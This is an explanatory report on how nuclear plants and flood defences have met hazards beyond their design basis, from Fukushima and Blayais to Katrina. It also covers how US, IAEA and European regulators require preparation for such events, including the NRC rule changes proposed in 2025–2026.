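TEPCO had reasons to doubt it. The government's disaster council had declined to plan for a great earthquake in a place that had never had one. The model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 showed no flooding of the main site. Five boreholes along the coast gave mixed evidence about that tsunami, with deposits in the two north of the plant and none in the three south of it. In 2009 the utilities asked JSCE to review its list of earthquake sources, and the review was still under way when the 2011 tsunami struck.

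The main criticism in the Director General's report, the summary volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, is that TEPCO took no interim measures during the waiting period and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), didn't require any. The company had raised its pump motors to suit the 6.1-metre estimate but had done nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators. The criticism is fair even if the doubts about the model were reasonable, because TEPCO could have waterproofed the generator rooms before seismologists agreed on the height of the wave.

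In 2006 TEPCO also presented a trial estimate that a tsunami higher than 10 metres would occur once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years. Even at the higher frequency, the chance of one in the next five years was about 1 in 20,000, but one came within that time. A mistaken model explains this much better than bad luck does. The IAEA experts report that TEPCO didn't treat the result as the actual frequency of tsunamis at the plant. NAIIC concluded that the company used a biased calculation to justify ignoring the need for countermeasures.

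Another operator did act on a new estimate. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a tsunami scenario that raised the expected height at the Tokai Daini plant from 4.9 to 5.7 metres. The Japan Atomic Power Company raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami was 5.4 metres high there, above the old estimate and below the new one. The change in the estimate was much smaller than the one TEPCO faced, and therefore easier to accept.

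Nuclear operators had also seen flooding disable equipment at other plants. The IAEA Director General lists three cases from the 12 years before the accident: a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India in 2004, and a burst fire-fighting pipe flooded a reactor building at TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007.

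### Incentives to leave a settled value alone

A higher design value costs money and implies that the old one was unsafe. NAIIC found that TEPCO judged the tsunami risk by whether it might force reactors to stop or weaken the company's position in lawsuits. From 2010, when regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents, the utilities lobbied to delay those rules for the same two reasons.

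The regulator, NISA, had little reason to challenge the operators because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all AC power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. It also accepted the JSCE tsunami method without checking its validity. The commission found that the power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up that method. When NISA required checks against new earthquake guidelines, TEPCO moved its own deadline from June 2009 to January 2016. The unfinished work included the tsunami evaluation.

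The commission called the disaster "manmade". Its evidence of collusion is strong because it had legal power to demand documents and used it when NISA failed to respond to its requests. Motives are harder to prove, and the IAEA Director General puts more weight on a shared belief that Japanese plants were already safe, which discouraged people from questioning how safe they were.

Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better evidence might have changed the minds of the people in charge if they sincerely believed the plant was safe. If they were protecting the company, they would have resisted that evidence, and someone without a stake in the answer needed the power to force a review of the design value. According to Japanese reports that the IAEA cites, the regulator didn't have that power. On the day of the accident, the licence still gave the design value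 as 3.1 metres, nine years after TEPCO's own estimate had risen to 5.7 metres.

### One flood, several defences

At first the plant responded to the earthquake as its designers intended. The three operating reactors shut down, and when the connection to the grid failed, the emergency diesel generators started. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, which could stop a 5.5-metre tsunami, held it back. The second wave came ten minutes after that and poured over them.

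The plant had 13 emergency generators. Ten depended on seawater for cooling, and the flood wrecked their pumps. The other three were air-cooled, which should have protected them from this failure. Two of these seem to have survived, but their switchgear was in a flooded basement, so they couldn't deliver power. The third, at Unit 6, stood in a separate building on higher ground and kept running. Operators later connected it to Unit 5, and both reactors shut down safely.

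Water also reached the batteries at Units 1, 2 and 4. Plans for a loss of AC power assumed that batteries would still supply DC power for eight hours, and nobody had written procedures for losing both. The operators at Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors.

If each of the 12 lost generators had independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all 12 would have been one in a septillion (10^24). But the same flood disabled them all, so the chance of losing them was at least the chance of a flood that high. The IAEA Director General reports that the tsunami challenged the first three levels of defence in depth at once. The Level 4 measures, for severe accidents, then lacked the electricity and instruments they needed.

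### Onagawa: the same estimate on higher ground

Tohoku Electric Power owns the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres further north. When the company designed the first reactor there, it estimated the tsunami at about 3 metres, nearly the same as TEPCO's figure, but it put the site at an elevation of 14.8 metres. IAEA (2012), the report of an inspection mission, explains that the company chose this elevation to allow for tsunamis in 869 and 1611 whose heights nobody knew. The 2011 wave reached 13.6 metres according to the mission and 13.8 according to the later technical volume, about a metre below the ground on which the reactors stood.

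The original design bases of the two plants were therefore wrong by about the same amount. Onagawa had margin for unknown tsunamis, whereas TEPCO had dug away much of the natural margin at its plant. Onagawa's operator, Tohoku Electric, also had more reason to worry, because its coast has V-shaped inlets that amplify waves, and historical tsunamis in the region had reached up to 38 metres.

High ground didn't keep all the water out. Regulators had required new sensors to measure the seawater level at the intakes. The usual pit at Unit 2 had no room for one, so the company installed it beside the pumps of a safety system. The tsunami forced water up the intake, through the sensor's container and along a pipe trench into the reactor building's basement. Watertight doors leaked because they could hold back water from only one side. The flood knocked out one of the unit's two residual heat removal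 trains and the cooling for two of its three emergency generators.

The height of the site had little to do with the unit's survival. The reactor was just starting up and gave off little heat, one of the five power lines to the plant still worked, and operators brought in portable pumps to save the other cooling train.

### Events treated as independent: Blayais

The flood at the Blayais nuclear plant, on the Gironde estuary in south-west France, came from a combination of hazards that the design rules had not covered. According to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, waves washed over the dikes on the night of 27 December 1999 and flooded the basements of two fuel buildings. The front dike stood 5.2 metres above the national datum, and the water reached about 5.0 to 5.3 metres. Two of the four reactors shut down, and the authorities rated the event level 2 on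 the seven-level international scale.

The rules did require designers to combine hazards. As the French regulator ASNR describes them, the design level at an estuary site was the highest of three cases:

- a thousand-year river flood with a very high tide;
- a large river flood and the collapse of a dam, with an ordinary tide;
- a thousand-year storm surge with a very high tide.

None of these cases includes the waves that wind raises on top of the surge. *Renforcement de la protection contre l'inondation*, by Aelbrecht, Benoit and Allilaire, identifies those waves as a key factor in the flood. It also reports that the flood didn't compromise the plant's overall safety. The operator, EDF, later built new sea defences to allow for the waves.

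The error matters because a surge and high waves usually have the same cause. Suppose a dangerous surge has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and dangerous waves have a 1 in 100 chance. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about one year in 100,000, and a designer might reasonably ignore the combination. But if every storm that brings the surge also brings the waves, they coincide in one year in 1,000. ASN's *Complementary safety assessments* notes that the 1999 storm also disrupted the electricity at Blayais and at Nogent, another French plant.

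### Earthquakes beyond the design basis

Plants have done much better when the ground shook harder than their designers expected. In July 2007 an earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's plant on the west coast of Japan. The peak acceleration recorded at the foundation of Unit 1 was 0.69 g (0.69 times the acceleration of gravity), about two and a half times its design value of 0.28 g. The operating reactors shut down and the plant kept its safety functions, but a transformer caught fire and a small amount of radioactive water leaked into the sea.

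The gap arose partly because the plant lay so close to the fault. Readings at Units 1 to 4 differed significantly from those at Units 5 to 7, and the IAEA concluded that conventional methods couldn't predict such differences.

In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake also shook North Anna, a two-reactor plant in Virginia, harder than its designers had planned for. Peak acceleration was about 0.26 g, compared with a design value of 0.12 g for structures on rock. Strong earthquakes are rare in the region, so the designers had little local data. Both reactors shut down and the plant lost its outside power. The four emergency generators started, but one failed within the hour and operators replaced it with a backup. The shaking moved 25 of the plant's 27 upright storage casks for spent fuel, some by more than 10 centimetres. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the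 Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the reactors to restart that November.

The 2011 earthquake shook the Onagawa nuclear plant harder than any nuclear plant had been shaken before. In parts of the reactor buildings, the shaking exceeded the design values by up to 46% at some frequencies. IAEA inspectors found the plant "remarkably undamaged". The worst damage from the shaking was to turbines and a high-voltage circuit breaker, which weren't safety equipment.

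Fukushima Daiichi is disputed evidence of seismic margin. Shaking at the foundation of Unit 2 reached 0.56 g, above the original design value of 0.25 g and the revised value of 0.45 g. The IAEA experts accepted TEPCO's finding that the earthquake caused no pipe break large enough to affect the accident. NAIIC thought a small coolant leak at Unit 1 was possible, and pointed out that nobody could inspect the equipment inside the containment vessels. The evidence favours the IAEA's view that the flood caused the accident, but Unit 1 is weaker evidence of margin than a plant that engineers could fully inspect.

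Japanese design rules help explain why the structures held. Engineers had to calculate the earthquake load in several ways and build for the most demanding result, including a constant sideways force three times the one in the ordinary building code. At Fukushima that constant force came to 0.47 g, almost twice the original dynamic value. Steel and concrete can also bend and crack before they fail. Electrical equipment stops working soon after water reaches it, so a flood slightly higher than planned can cause sudden failure, while slightly stronger shaking usually doesn't.

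The inspectors at Onagawa did not know how much of the plant's strength came from its original design and how much from upgrades after earlier earthquakes. This makes it hard to say how far other plants could count on the same margin.

### New Orleans: failure below the planned load

Some defences fail before the load reaches the design value. The US Army Corps of Engineers planned the levees and floodwalls around New Orleans for the Standard Project Hurricane, a model storm from 1959. It represented the most severe combination of weather planners considered reasonably characteristic of the region, so by definition it excluded rarer, stronger storms.

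Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. The Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force, which the Army Corps of Engineers set up to investigate, counted 50 major breaches. Most happened after water rose over the top of a levee or wall and eroded the soil behind it, as one would expect when a storm exceeds the design basis. Four were foundation failures where the water hadn't reached the top of the wall. The designers hadn't allowed for a gap that opened between the wall and the soil as the water pushed against the wall.

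Some walls were also lower than planned because the land had sunk and engineers had used outdated reference levels. Some structures along one canal stood more than 0.6 metres below their intended height. Anyone who calculated the city's margin from the drawings would have overestimated it.

### How often design bases fail, and how far margin reaches

| Event | Design value | Observed value | Ratio | Result |
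|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, tsunami | 3.1 m | 13.1 m | 4.2 | Three core meltdowns |
| Onagawa, tsunami | About 3 m | 13.6–13.8 m | About 4.6 | Partial flooding; safe shutdown |
| Blayais, flood | 5.2 m (front dike) | 5.0–5.3 m, plus waves | About 1 | Basements flooded; safe shutdown |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, shaking | 0.28 g | 0.69 g | 2.5 | Safe shutdown |
| North Anna, shaking | 0.12 g | 0.26 g | 2.2 | Safe shutdown |
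| Fukushima Daiichi, shaking | 0.25 g | 0.56 g | 2.2 | No serious damage found; disputed for Unit 1 |

The ratio of an event's size to the size engineers planned for is, by itself, a poor guide to the damage. Water at about the height of the dike flooded buildings at Blayais. Shaking at two and a half times the design value did little damage to the safety systems at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The tsunami at Onagawa exceeded the plant's original estimate by a larger factor than the tsunami at Fukushima exceeded the estimate there.

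These cases are a poor guide to how often design bases fail, because they aren't a random sample. Inquiries follow disasters and near misses, while an exceedance that causes no damage may be recorded only in a technical file. A list compiled from inquiries therefore exaggerates the share of exceedances that cause harm. Plants that have never experienced a large earthquake or flood don't help either, because decades of safe operation in calm conditions don't test a seawall.

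Counting every exceedance across a fleet of plants avoids part of the problem. In a 2014 judgment against restarting the Ohi plant, Japan's Fukui District Court counted five times since 2005 when earthquake shaking had exceeded the level assumed for a nuclear plant: at Onagawa in 2005 and 2011, at Shika and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, and at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2018.

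Japan had 17 nuclear sites, so five exceedances in a decade amount to one for every 34 site-years. The IAEA mission gives the older Japanese design earthquakes return periods of 10,000 years or more, which would imply about 0.02 exceedances in that time. Starting the count in 2005 is unfair to the designers, because the run of exceedances began then. But even if all 17 sites had operated for 40 years with no other exceedances, the rate would be one in 136 site-years, more than 70 times the expected rate.

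The count also depends on which design value one uses. At Fukushima Daini, which isn't on the court's list, the shaking in 2011 exceeded the original values at two of the four reactors but stayed below the revised values at all of them. Two of the five exceedances came from the same earthquake, so they aren't independent evidence. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of that size, although Japan is too seismically active for its rate to apply to other countries.

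The same figures give more reason for confidence in safety margins. Adding North Anna to the court's five gives six cases in which shaking exceeded the design basis, and none is known to have caused a severe accident by itself. But six is a small sample. Even if each exceedance had a 39% chance of leading to a severe accident, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in six cases. Shaking at the plants in the table was at most two and a half times the design value, so their survival is no evidence that a plant could withstand four times the design value, as the tsunami reached at Fukushima.

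## What nuclear regulators require beyond the design basis

Margin protects a plant only up to a limit that the operator may not know, so nuclear regulators also require operators to prepare for certain events beyond the design basis. In the United States, licensing reviews excluded such events through the 1970s. Regulators added the current rules one at a time, mostly after an accident, a near miss or an attack had made the exclusion hard to defend.

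### Class 9 accidents and Three Mile Island

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American reactors before the NRC, sorted reactor accidents into nine classes for environmental reviews. Class 1 covered trivial releases. Class 8 covered the accidents that designers had to analyse, such as a large break in a cooling pipe. Class 9 covered anything worse, meaning successive failures that overwhelmed the safety systems. The Commission accepted that a Class 9 accident could be severe, but it considered the probability so low that licence applicants didn't have to discuss one.

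The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to calculate that probability systematically. The team listed events that could start an accident at two representative plants and drew a tree for each event, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. They estimated the chance of each failure from the failure rates of valves, pumps and people, then multiplied the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along each path. For example, if a disturbance happens once in ten years, one system fails to respond one time in 1,000 and its backup fails one time in 100, the whole sequence has a frequency of once in a million years.

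The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, or one every 200 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. Large pipe breaks contributed little to the total, although engineers had designed the emergency cooling systems around them. Small leaks, ordinary disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more because they happened more often and could combine.

In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which had the same effect as a small leak. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, so people nearby received very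 small doses of radiation.

The accident matched the description of Class 9, and it began with faults that each looked manageable. In June 1980 the NRC dropped the Class 9 policy and told its staff to consider core melts in environmental reviews. It also required better emergency planning around plants and, at some reactors, nitrogen in the containment to keep hydrogen from burning.

### Failed shutdowns and station blackouts

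Rasmussen's team had also found significant risk in two combinations of failures that regulators hadn't required designers to plan for. In one, the reactor fails to shut down after an ordinary disturbance. In the other, called a station blackout, the plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators.

Regulators and manufacturers argued about failed shutdowns for more than a decade. The manufacturers considered them too unlikely to need special equipment, since a reactor has many control rods and more than one signal to insert them. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama didn't go in fully. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have released the rods at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later, and investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days before.

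The NRC adopted its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984. The rule requires specific equipment rather than proof that the main shutdown system will work. Pressurised-water reactors must have equipment, separate from the shutdown system and of a different kind, that starts the backup feedwater and stops the turbine. Boiling-water reactors must have another way to insert the control rods, a system that injects boron to absorb neutrons, and an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core.

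Blackouts were harder to dismiss than they had seemed because a single fault can disable all of a plant's emergency generators. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 400, and a blackout happens once every 4,000 years. But if a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, also disables both one time in 100, a blackout happens about once every 800 years.

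A 1988 rule, 10 CFR 50.63, requires every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The rule is in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the part of the federal code that covers most American reactors. The required time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the local grid fails and how long repairs usually take. For most plants it was four or eight hours. The blackout at Fukushima Daiichi lasted more than a week, so even this rule's limit was far too short for an accident like that one.

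In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC says it added requirements when risk studies and operating experience revealed dangers outside the original list of events. It also says that, in its experience, operators can handle blackouts and failed shutdowns adequately without the strict treatment that design-basis events receive.

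### Large fires and explosions

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC eventually left airliner crashes out of the design basis threat, the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. But in February 2002 it ordered operators to prepare for the damage that such a crash could do, and in 2009 it made the order a permanent rule.

Operators must assume that an explosion or fire has destroyed a large area of the plant. They need plans for fighting the fire, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing the release of radiation with whatever equipment remains. The plans don't depend on the cause, so an operator doesn't need to estimate how likely an attack is or how it would happen. The NRC could therefore require some protection from the consequences of an aircraft attack without requiring guards to defend against one.

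A separate 2009 rule requires the designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft crashing into the reactor. They may use realistic assumptions, and they must show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would be similarly protected.

### FLEX and 10 CFR 50.155

In July 2011 an NRC task force on the Fukushima accident called the American rules for events beyond the design basis a "patchwork". It recommended a single coherent framework, which the NRC never adopted. Instead, in March 2012, the NRC issued three orders requiring strategies for coping with a long loss of power, stronger containment vents at certain boiling-water reactors, and reliable water-level gauges in spent-fuel pools, where used fuel cools under water for years. The nuclear industry called its response to the first order FLEX, for "diverse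 and flexible coping strategies".

NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, the notice of the final rule in 2019, turned the orders on strategies and gauges into a general requirement, 10 CFR 50.155. The text is in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. Operators must develop strategies for natural events more severe than the plant's design basis. They don't have to choose a particular flood or earthquake. They start by assuming that the plant has lost all AC power and, at the same time, normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away its heat. From there they must keep or restore three functions:

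- *Core cooling:* fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down and will melt if nothing removes it.
- *Containment:* the structure around the reactor must stay closed enough to hold in radioactive material.
- *Spent-fuel cooling:* the pool must keep enough water over the used fuel.

The strategies have to work across the whole site, since one flood can hit every reactor at once. Operators must be able to sustain the strategies "indefinitely" with outside help.

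FLEX divides the response into three phases. In the first, the crew relies on installed equipment that needs no AC power, such as batteries and a pump that runs on the reactor's steam. In the second, the crew brings out portable pumps, generators and hoses stored on site. In the third, heavier equipment comes from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which the industry set up to deliver to any American plant within about 24 hours.

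Portable equipment is enough because a reactor's heat output falls quickly after shutdown. A day later, a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power gives off about 15 megawatts. That boils away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour, which is less than a fire engine can pump.

The margin in such a plan is time. Suppose the batteries last eight hours and workers need five to clear debris, move a generator into place and connect it. They have three hours to spare, so if a blocked road delays them by four hours, the instruments lose power before the generator starts. An operator can gain time by turning off nonessential equipment or by storing the generator closer.

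The industry's FLEX guidance normally assumes that a plant's batteries will survive, although the flood at Fukushima Daiichi reached those of three reactors. It includes separate instructions for running the steam-driven pump by hand if the batteries are lost. The rule also requires only that operators "reasonably" protect the portable equipment against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. A larger flood could therefore reach both the portable equipment and the equipment it is meant to replace.

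### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

The IAEA's 2016 design standard, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), has the coherent framework that the American task force wanted. It places design extension conditions between design-basis accidents and the accidents that designers may leave out. These conditions are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve additional failures, but the designer must still analyse and prepare for them. The designer may use best-estimate methods but must keep any release of radioactive material within acceptable limits.

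In some design extension conditions, such as a station blackout, the fuel has not been seriously damaged, and the goal is to prevent the core from melting. In others, the core is already melting, and the goal is to keep the containment working. Some newer reactors have a chamber under the reactor vessel where molten fuel can spread out and cool, so that it doesn't eat through the concrete floor. Designers would have no reason to include this chamber if they were allowed to assume that the core never melts.

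Designers choose these conditions using engineering judgement together with deterministic and probabilistic analysis. The list can still miss something. After Fukushima, the IAEA added a further safeguard to the standard, which requires equipment that is the last protection against a large or early release to have adequate margin against natural hazards above the design level.

Some nuclear accidents would be too severe for any later measure to contain, such as a core that melts while the reactor is still at high pressure and then blasts through the containment. Designers must show that they have "practically eliminated" such accidents, meaning that the accidents are either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. For the high-pressure melt, designers can add valves that release the pressure before the reactor vessel fails. This requirement applies to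 large releases of radioactive material, for which limited evacuation and food restrictions would not be enough, and to early releases, for which those measures would come too late.

Under both practical elimination and the Class 9 exclusion, very low probability justifies having no further defence. But the Atomic Energy Commission assumed the low probability for reactors in general, whereas the IAEA requires an argument for each type of accident, tied to features of the design. Whether an accident is "extremely unlikely" can still be disputed, because nobody can check a calculated frequency of one in ten million years against experience. Showing that a valve opens by a simple physical mechanism is more convincing than multiplying several small failure rates, and the IAEA advises against relying on a numerical cut-off alone.

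### Stress tests and France's hardened safety core

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, European leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the European Union. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Operators had to work out how severe an earthquake or flood could become before the plant lost a basic safety function or damage to the fuel became unavoidable. They also had to identify any "cliff edges" before that point, where a slightly more severe event would make conditions much worse, and propose improvements.

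The operator of a plant built for a 5-metre flood might find that water enters a pump room through a cable opening at 5.2 metres but doesn't reach the electrical switchgear until 6 metres. Sealing the opening would add 80 centimetres of protection at little cost. This is true whether a 5.2-metre flood comes once in 1,000 years or once in a million, so the operator can seal the opening before experts agree on the frequency.

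For power and cooling, the tests assumed that the defences failed one after another, however improbable that was. Operators reported how long staff would have before the fuel was damaged. In its 2012 report on the results, the European Commission said that staff at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore the lost functions. It estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

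The tests had no pass mark and left out deliberate attacks, which a separate group considered. Many operators estimated their margins by engineering judgement instead of new calculations, and the peer reviewers found that countries had assessed margins and cliff edges quite differently. The results are therefore more useful for finding a given plant's weak points than for judging which country's plants are safest.

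France went furthest in requiring new equipment in response to the results. In June 2012 its nuclear regulator, ASN, required each plant to have a "hardened safety core", a limited set of equipment and arrangements that must keep working in extreme conditions. The core has to prevent a severe accident or limit its progress, prevent massive releases, and allow staff to manage the crisis. ASN later required it to withstand an earthquake level at least 50% above the one the plant had been built for, with a return period of at least 20,000 years. The equipment includes an extra diesel generator for each reactor, housed in its own strong building, and another water source. The operator, EDF, also created a rapid response force that can bring people and equipment to any site within 24 hours.

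The French approach avoids a flaw in FLEX by requiring the last defences to withstand more than the rest of the plant. It costs more and takes much longer to put in place. American operators had most of their FLEX equipment in place by the end of 2016, while EDF finished installing the diesel generators around the end of 2020 and expected other parts of the hardened core to take well over a decade. The hardened core also has a design level, which an earthquake could exceed. Portable equipment has no such fixed level, provided it survives and the crew can get it to where it is needed.

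### Lighter rules for rarer events

| | Design-basis accident | Event beyond the design basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A chosen event, such as a pipe break | Often the loss of a function, whatever the cause |
| Analysis | Conservative | Best estimate |
| Further failures | One more failure in the safety systems | Usually none beyond those already assumed |
| Equipment | Safety-grade, under full nuclear quality rules | Commercial equipment, if it can do the job |
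| Goal | Stay within set limits on damage and dose | Keep or restore the main safety functions |

Regulators relaxed the standards on purpose. A safety-grade pump needs documented materials, special testing and approved suppliers, which can make it many times as expensive as an ordinary pump of the same size. If the NRC had applied those rules to FLEX, operators would probably have bought fewer pumps. Best-estimate analysis can also prevent mistakes, because a crew that plans on pessimistic figures might abandon a reactor it could still save, or send its only generator to the wrong place first.

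Operators may also change their FLEX arrangements without asking the NRC, as long as they document that they still comply. Equipment that nobody expects to use may decay. In spring 2011, NRC inspectors checked the measures that plants had adopted after the 2001 attacks. At some plants, pumps failed their tests, equipment was missing, or later changes to the plant had made the plans unworkable. The inspectors found these faults only because an accident in Japan had prompted them to look. Most plants could still carry out their strategies.

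### The Commission narrows the 2019 rule

The main dispute over 10 CFR 50.155 concerned new estimates of natural hazards. In 2012 the NRC had told operators to use current methods to reassess the floods and earthquakes that could strike their sites. At many plants the new figures exceeded the design basis. NRC staff wanted the rule to require that FLEX work in those larger events.

NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that the commissioners removed the staff's proposed requirements on reassessed hazards, drills and some parts of training. The final text also omits a requirement, drafted by NRC staff, to integrate the strategies with the plant's emergency procedures. In 2015 the Commission had already declined to make the guidelines for managing a core melt compulsory, leaving them as a voluntary industry commitment.

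The NRC approved the rule in January 2019 in a final vote of 3 to 2 along party lines, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The three Republicans said the rule completed nearly eight years of safety work. They thought the NRC could handle new hazard estimates plant by plant and order changes where it found a need. The two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that operators could keep planning emergency measures around old data.

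The dissenters had the better argument about what the rule should say. If a plant's design flood is 5 metres and the new estimate is 7 metres, the rule as adopted lets the operator store its emergency pumps where a 6-metre flood would ruin them. In practice, operators had assessed their FLEX strategies against the new hazards under industry guidance, and many made changes, which reduced the gap in protection. But the NRC can enforce a rule more easily than a voluntary improvement, especially after the plant has changed owners or the people who made the improvement have retired.

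### Cost-benefit tests, filtered vents and the price of FLEX

Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must normally show that a new requirement for a licensed plant would substantially increase protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost. The rule exempts measures needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the law requires. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires.

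Whether the NRC must show that a measure's benefits exceed its costs therefore depends on how it classifies the measure. It justified the 1988 blackout rule by weighing its costs against its benefits. It imposed FLEX in 2012 as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. For the gauges in spent-fuel pools, it exempted itself from the backfit rule altogether.

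The industry estimated that it spent about $4 billion in total after Fukushima, or roughly $40 million per reactor, including FLEX, vents and hazard studies. Suppose that a severe accident costs $200 billion, close to the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, and that 100 reactors each run for another 20 years. The spending would then pay for itself if it prevented one accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation. That benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it directly.

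Filtered vents were the most disputed case. In a severe accident, steam and gas can build up until the containment fails. Opening a vent relieves the pressure but lets radioactive material out, and a filter catches most of it. Sweden, Germany, France and Switzerland fitted filters after Chernobyl. In 2012 the NRC staff recommended them for 31 American boiling-water reactors with relatively small containments, at about $15 million each. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could put in dollars were less than the cost, and based their recommendation partly on the value of defence in depth.

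In 2013 the Commission ordered vents that would work during a core melt, but postponed the decision on filters. After further analysis, the staff found that the risk to individuals was already far below the NRC's safety goals, and that adding water to the containment would itself trap much of the radioactive material. The Commission dropped the filter proposal in 2015.

The expected benefit of a filter is the yearly frequency of the accident, multiplied by the damage the filter would prevent and by the years the plant has left. If an accident comes once in 100,000 years, a filter that would prevent $20 billion of damage at a plant with 20 years left has an expected benefit of $4 million, without discounting. If the filter costs $15 million, it fails the cost-benefit test. It would break even at about one accident in 27,000 years.

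Experience suggests a much higher frequency. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total and had had five well-known core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. At that rate, one melt per 2,900 years of operation, the filter would be worth about $140 million. The historical rate is surely too pessimistic for an American plant today, because Chernobyl had a very different design, the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, and operators have made improvements since. But the calculated rate depends on analysts having thought of all the important ways an accident could happen, and most of the events that led to these rules were ones they had left out or thought too rare to matter.

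Supporters of the cost-benefit test reply that regulators could otherwise demand protection against one improbable event after another, until plants closed or operators neglected more ordinary dangers. This is a fair reason to limit the cost of what regulators can demand, but a weaker reason to trust a single estimate of accident frequency. A regulator could ask for the cost-benefit result at several frequencies before deciding. Since 2014, European law has instead required EU countries to treat avoiding early and large radioactive releases as an objective for existing reactors, and to make improvements that are "reasonably practicable".

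### The US overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all its regulations and to focus reactor safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". By late 2026 the order had led to many proposals about events beyond the design basis but little final law. The July 2026 edition of the federal code still has 10 CFR 50.155 as the NRC adopted it in 2019. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October 2026. The change lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from government reactor projects and has no direct bearing on severe accidents.

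The most relevant proposal, from July 2026, would add general definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to 10 CFR 50.2. The existing definition of the first term is in a section on electrical equipment, and 10 CFR 50.2 has never defined the second. Draft guidance would sort events into the two groups, mainly by how often the starting event is likely to happen. For the rarer group, designers could use less conservative analysis and wouldn't have to rely only on safety-grade equipment. The definitions would be compulsory for new applications and optional for existing plants.

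The NRC says its proposal would not change how it treats blackouts, failed shutdowns and other events that already have their own rules. Some events without a specific rule could drop out of consideration altogether if the analysis found them "non-credible". The agency argues that the current list of events suits large water-cooled reactors and can force designers of other types to analyse unrealistic accidents. It expects the whole proposal, which also covers many unrelated matters, to save the industry and the government $1.86 billion before discounting.

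A formal category for events beyond the design basis would make the patchwork of requirements that the task force criticised in 2011 more consistent. The NRC also has decades of operating data that the Atomic Energy Commission lacked when it set Class 9 aside. However, loss of the grid is common and becomes a blackout only if the generators also fail. Sorting events by the frequency of the starting event alone would not single out that combination, and it could miss a dangerous combination that has no rule of its own yet. The NRC says that applicants may classify whole sequences instead, but it didn't want to require this because it would usually take a full risk assessment.

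Two other proposals could weaken protection against extreme events. In December 2025 the NRC proposed a conditional expiry date for the rule on aircraft crashes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In September 2026 it proposed a graded approach to earthquake design and a change in how it sets new requirements for existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). If that change set a higher standard for justifying new requirements, the NRC would find it harder to turn lessons from the next accident into rules.

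The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the September proposal keeps strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints. Senators supported the aim of efficient regulation in a letter to Nieh dated 18 September, but questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect of 27 rulemakings on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes Nieh as expecting the commissioners to review a final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

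## How much harm can lie beyond a threshold, and limits on total risk

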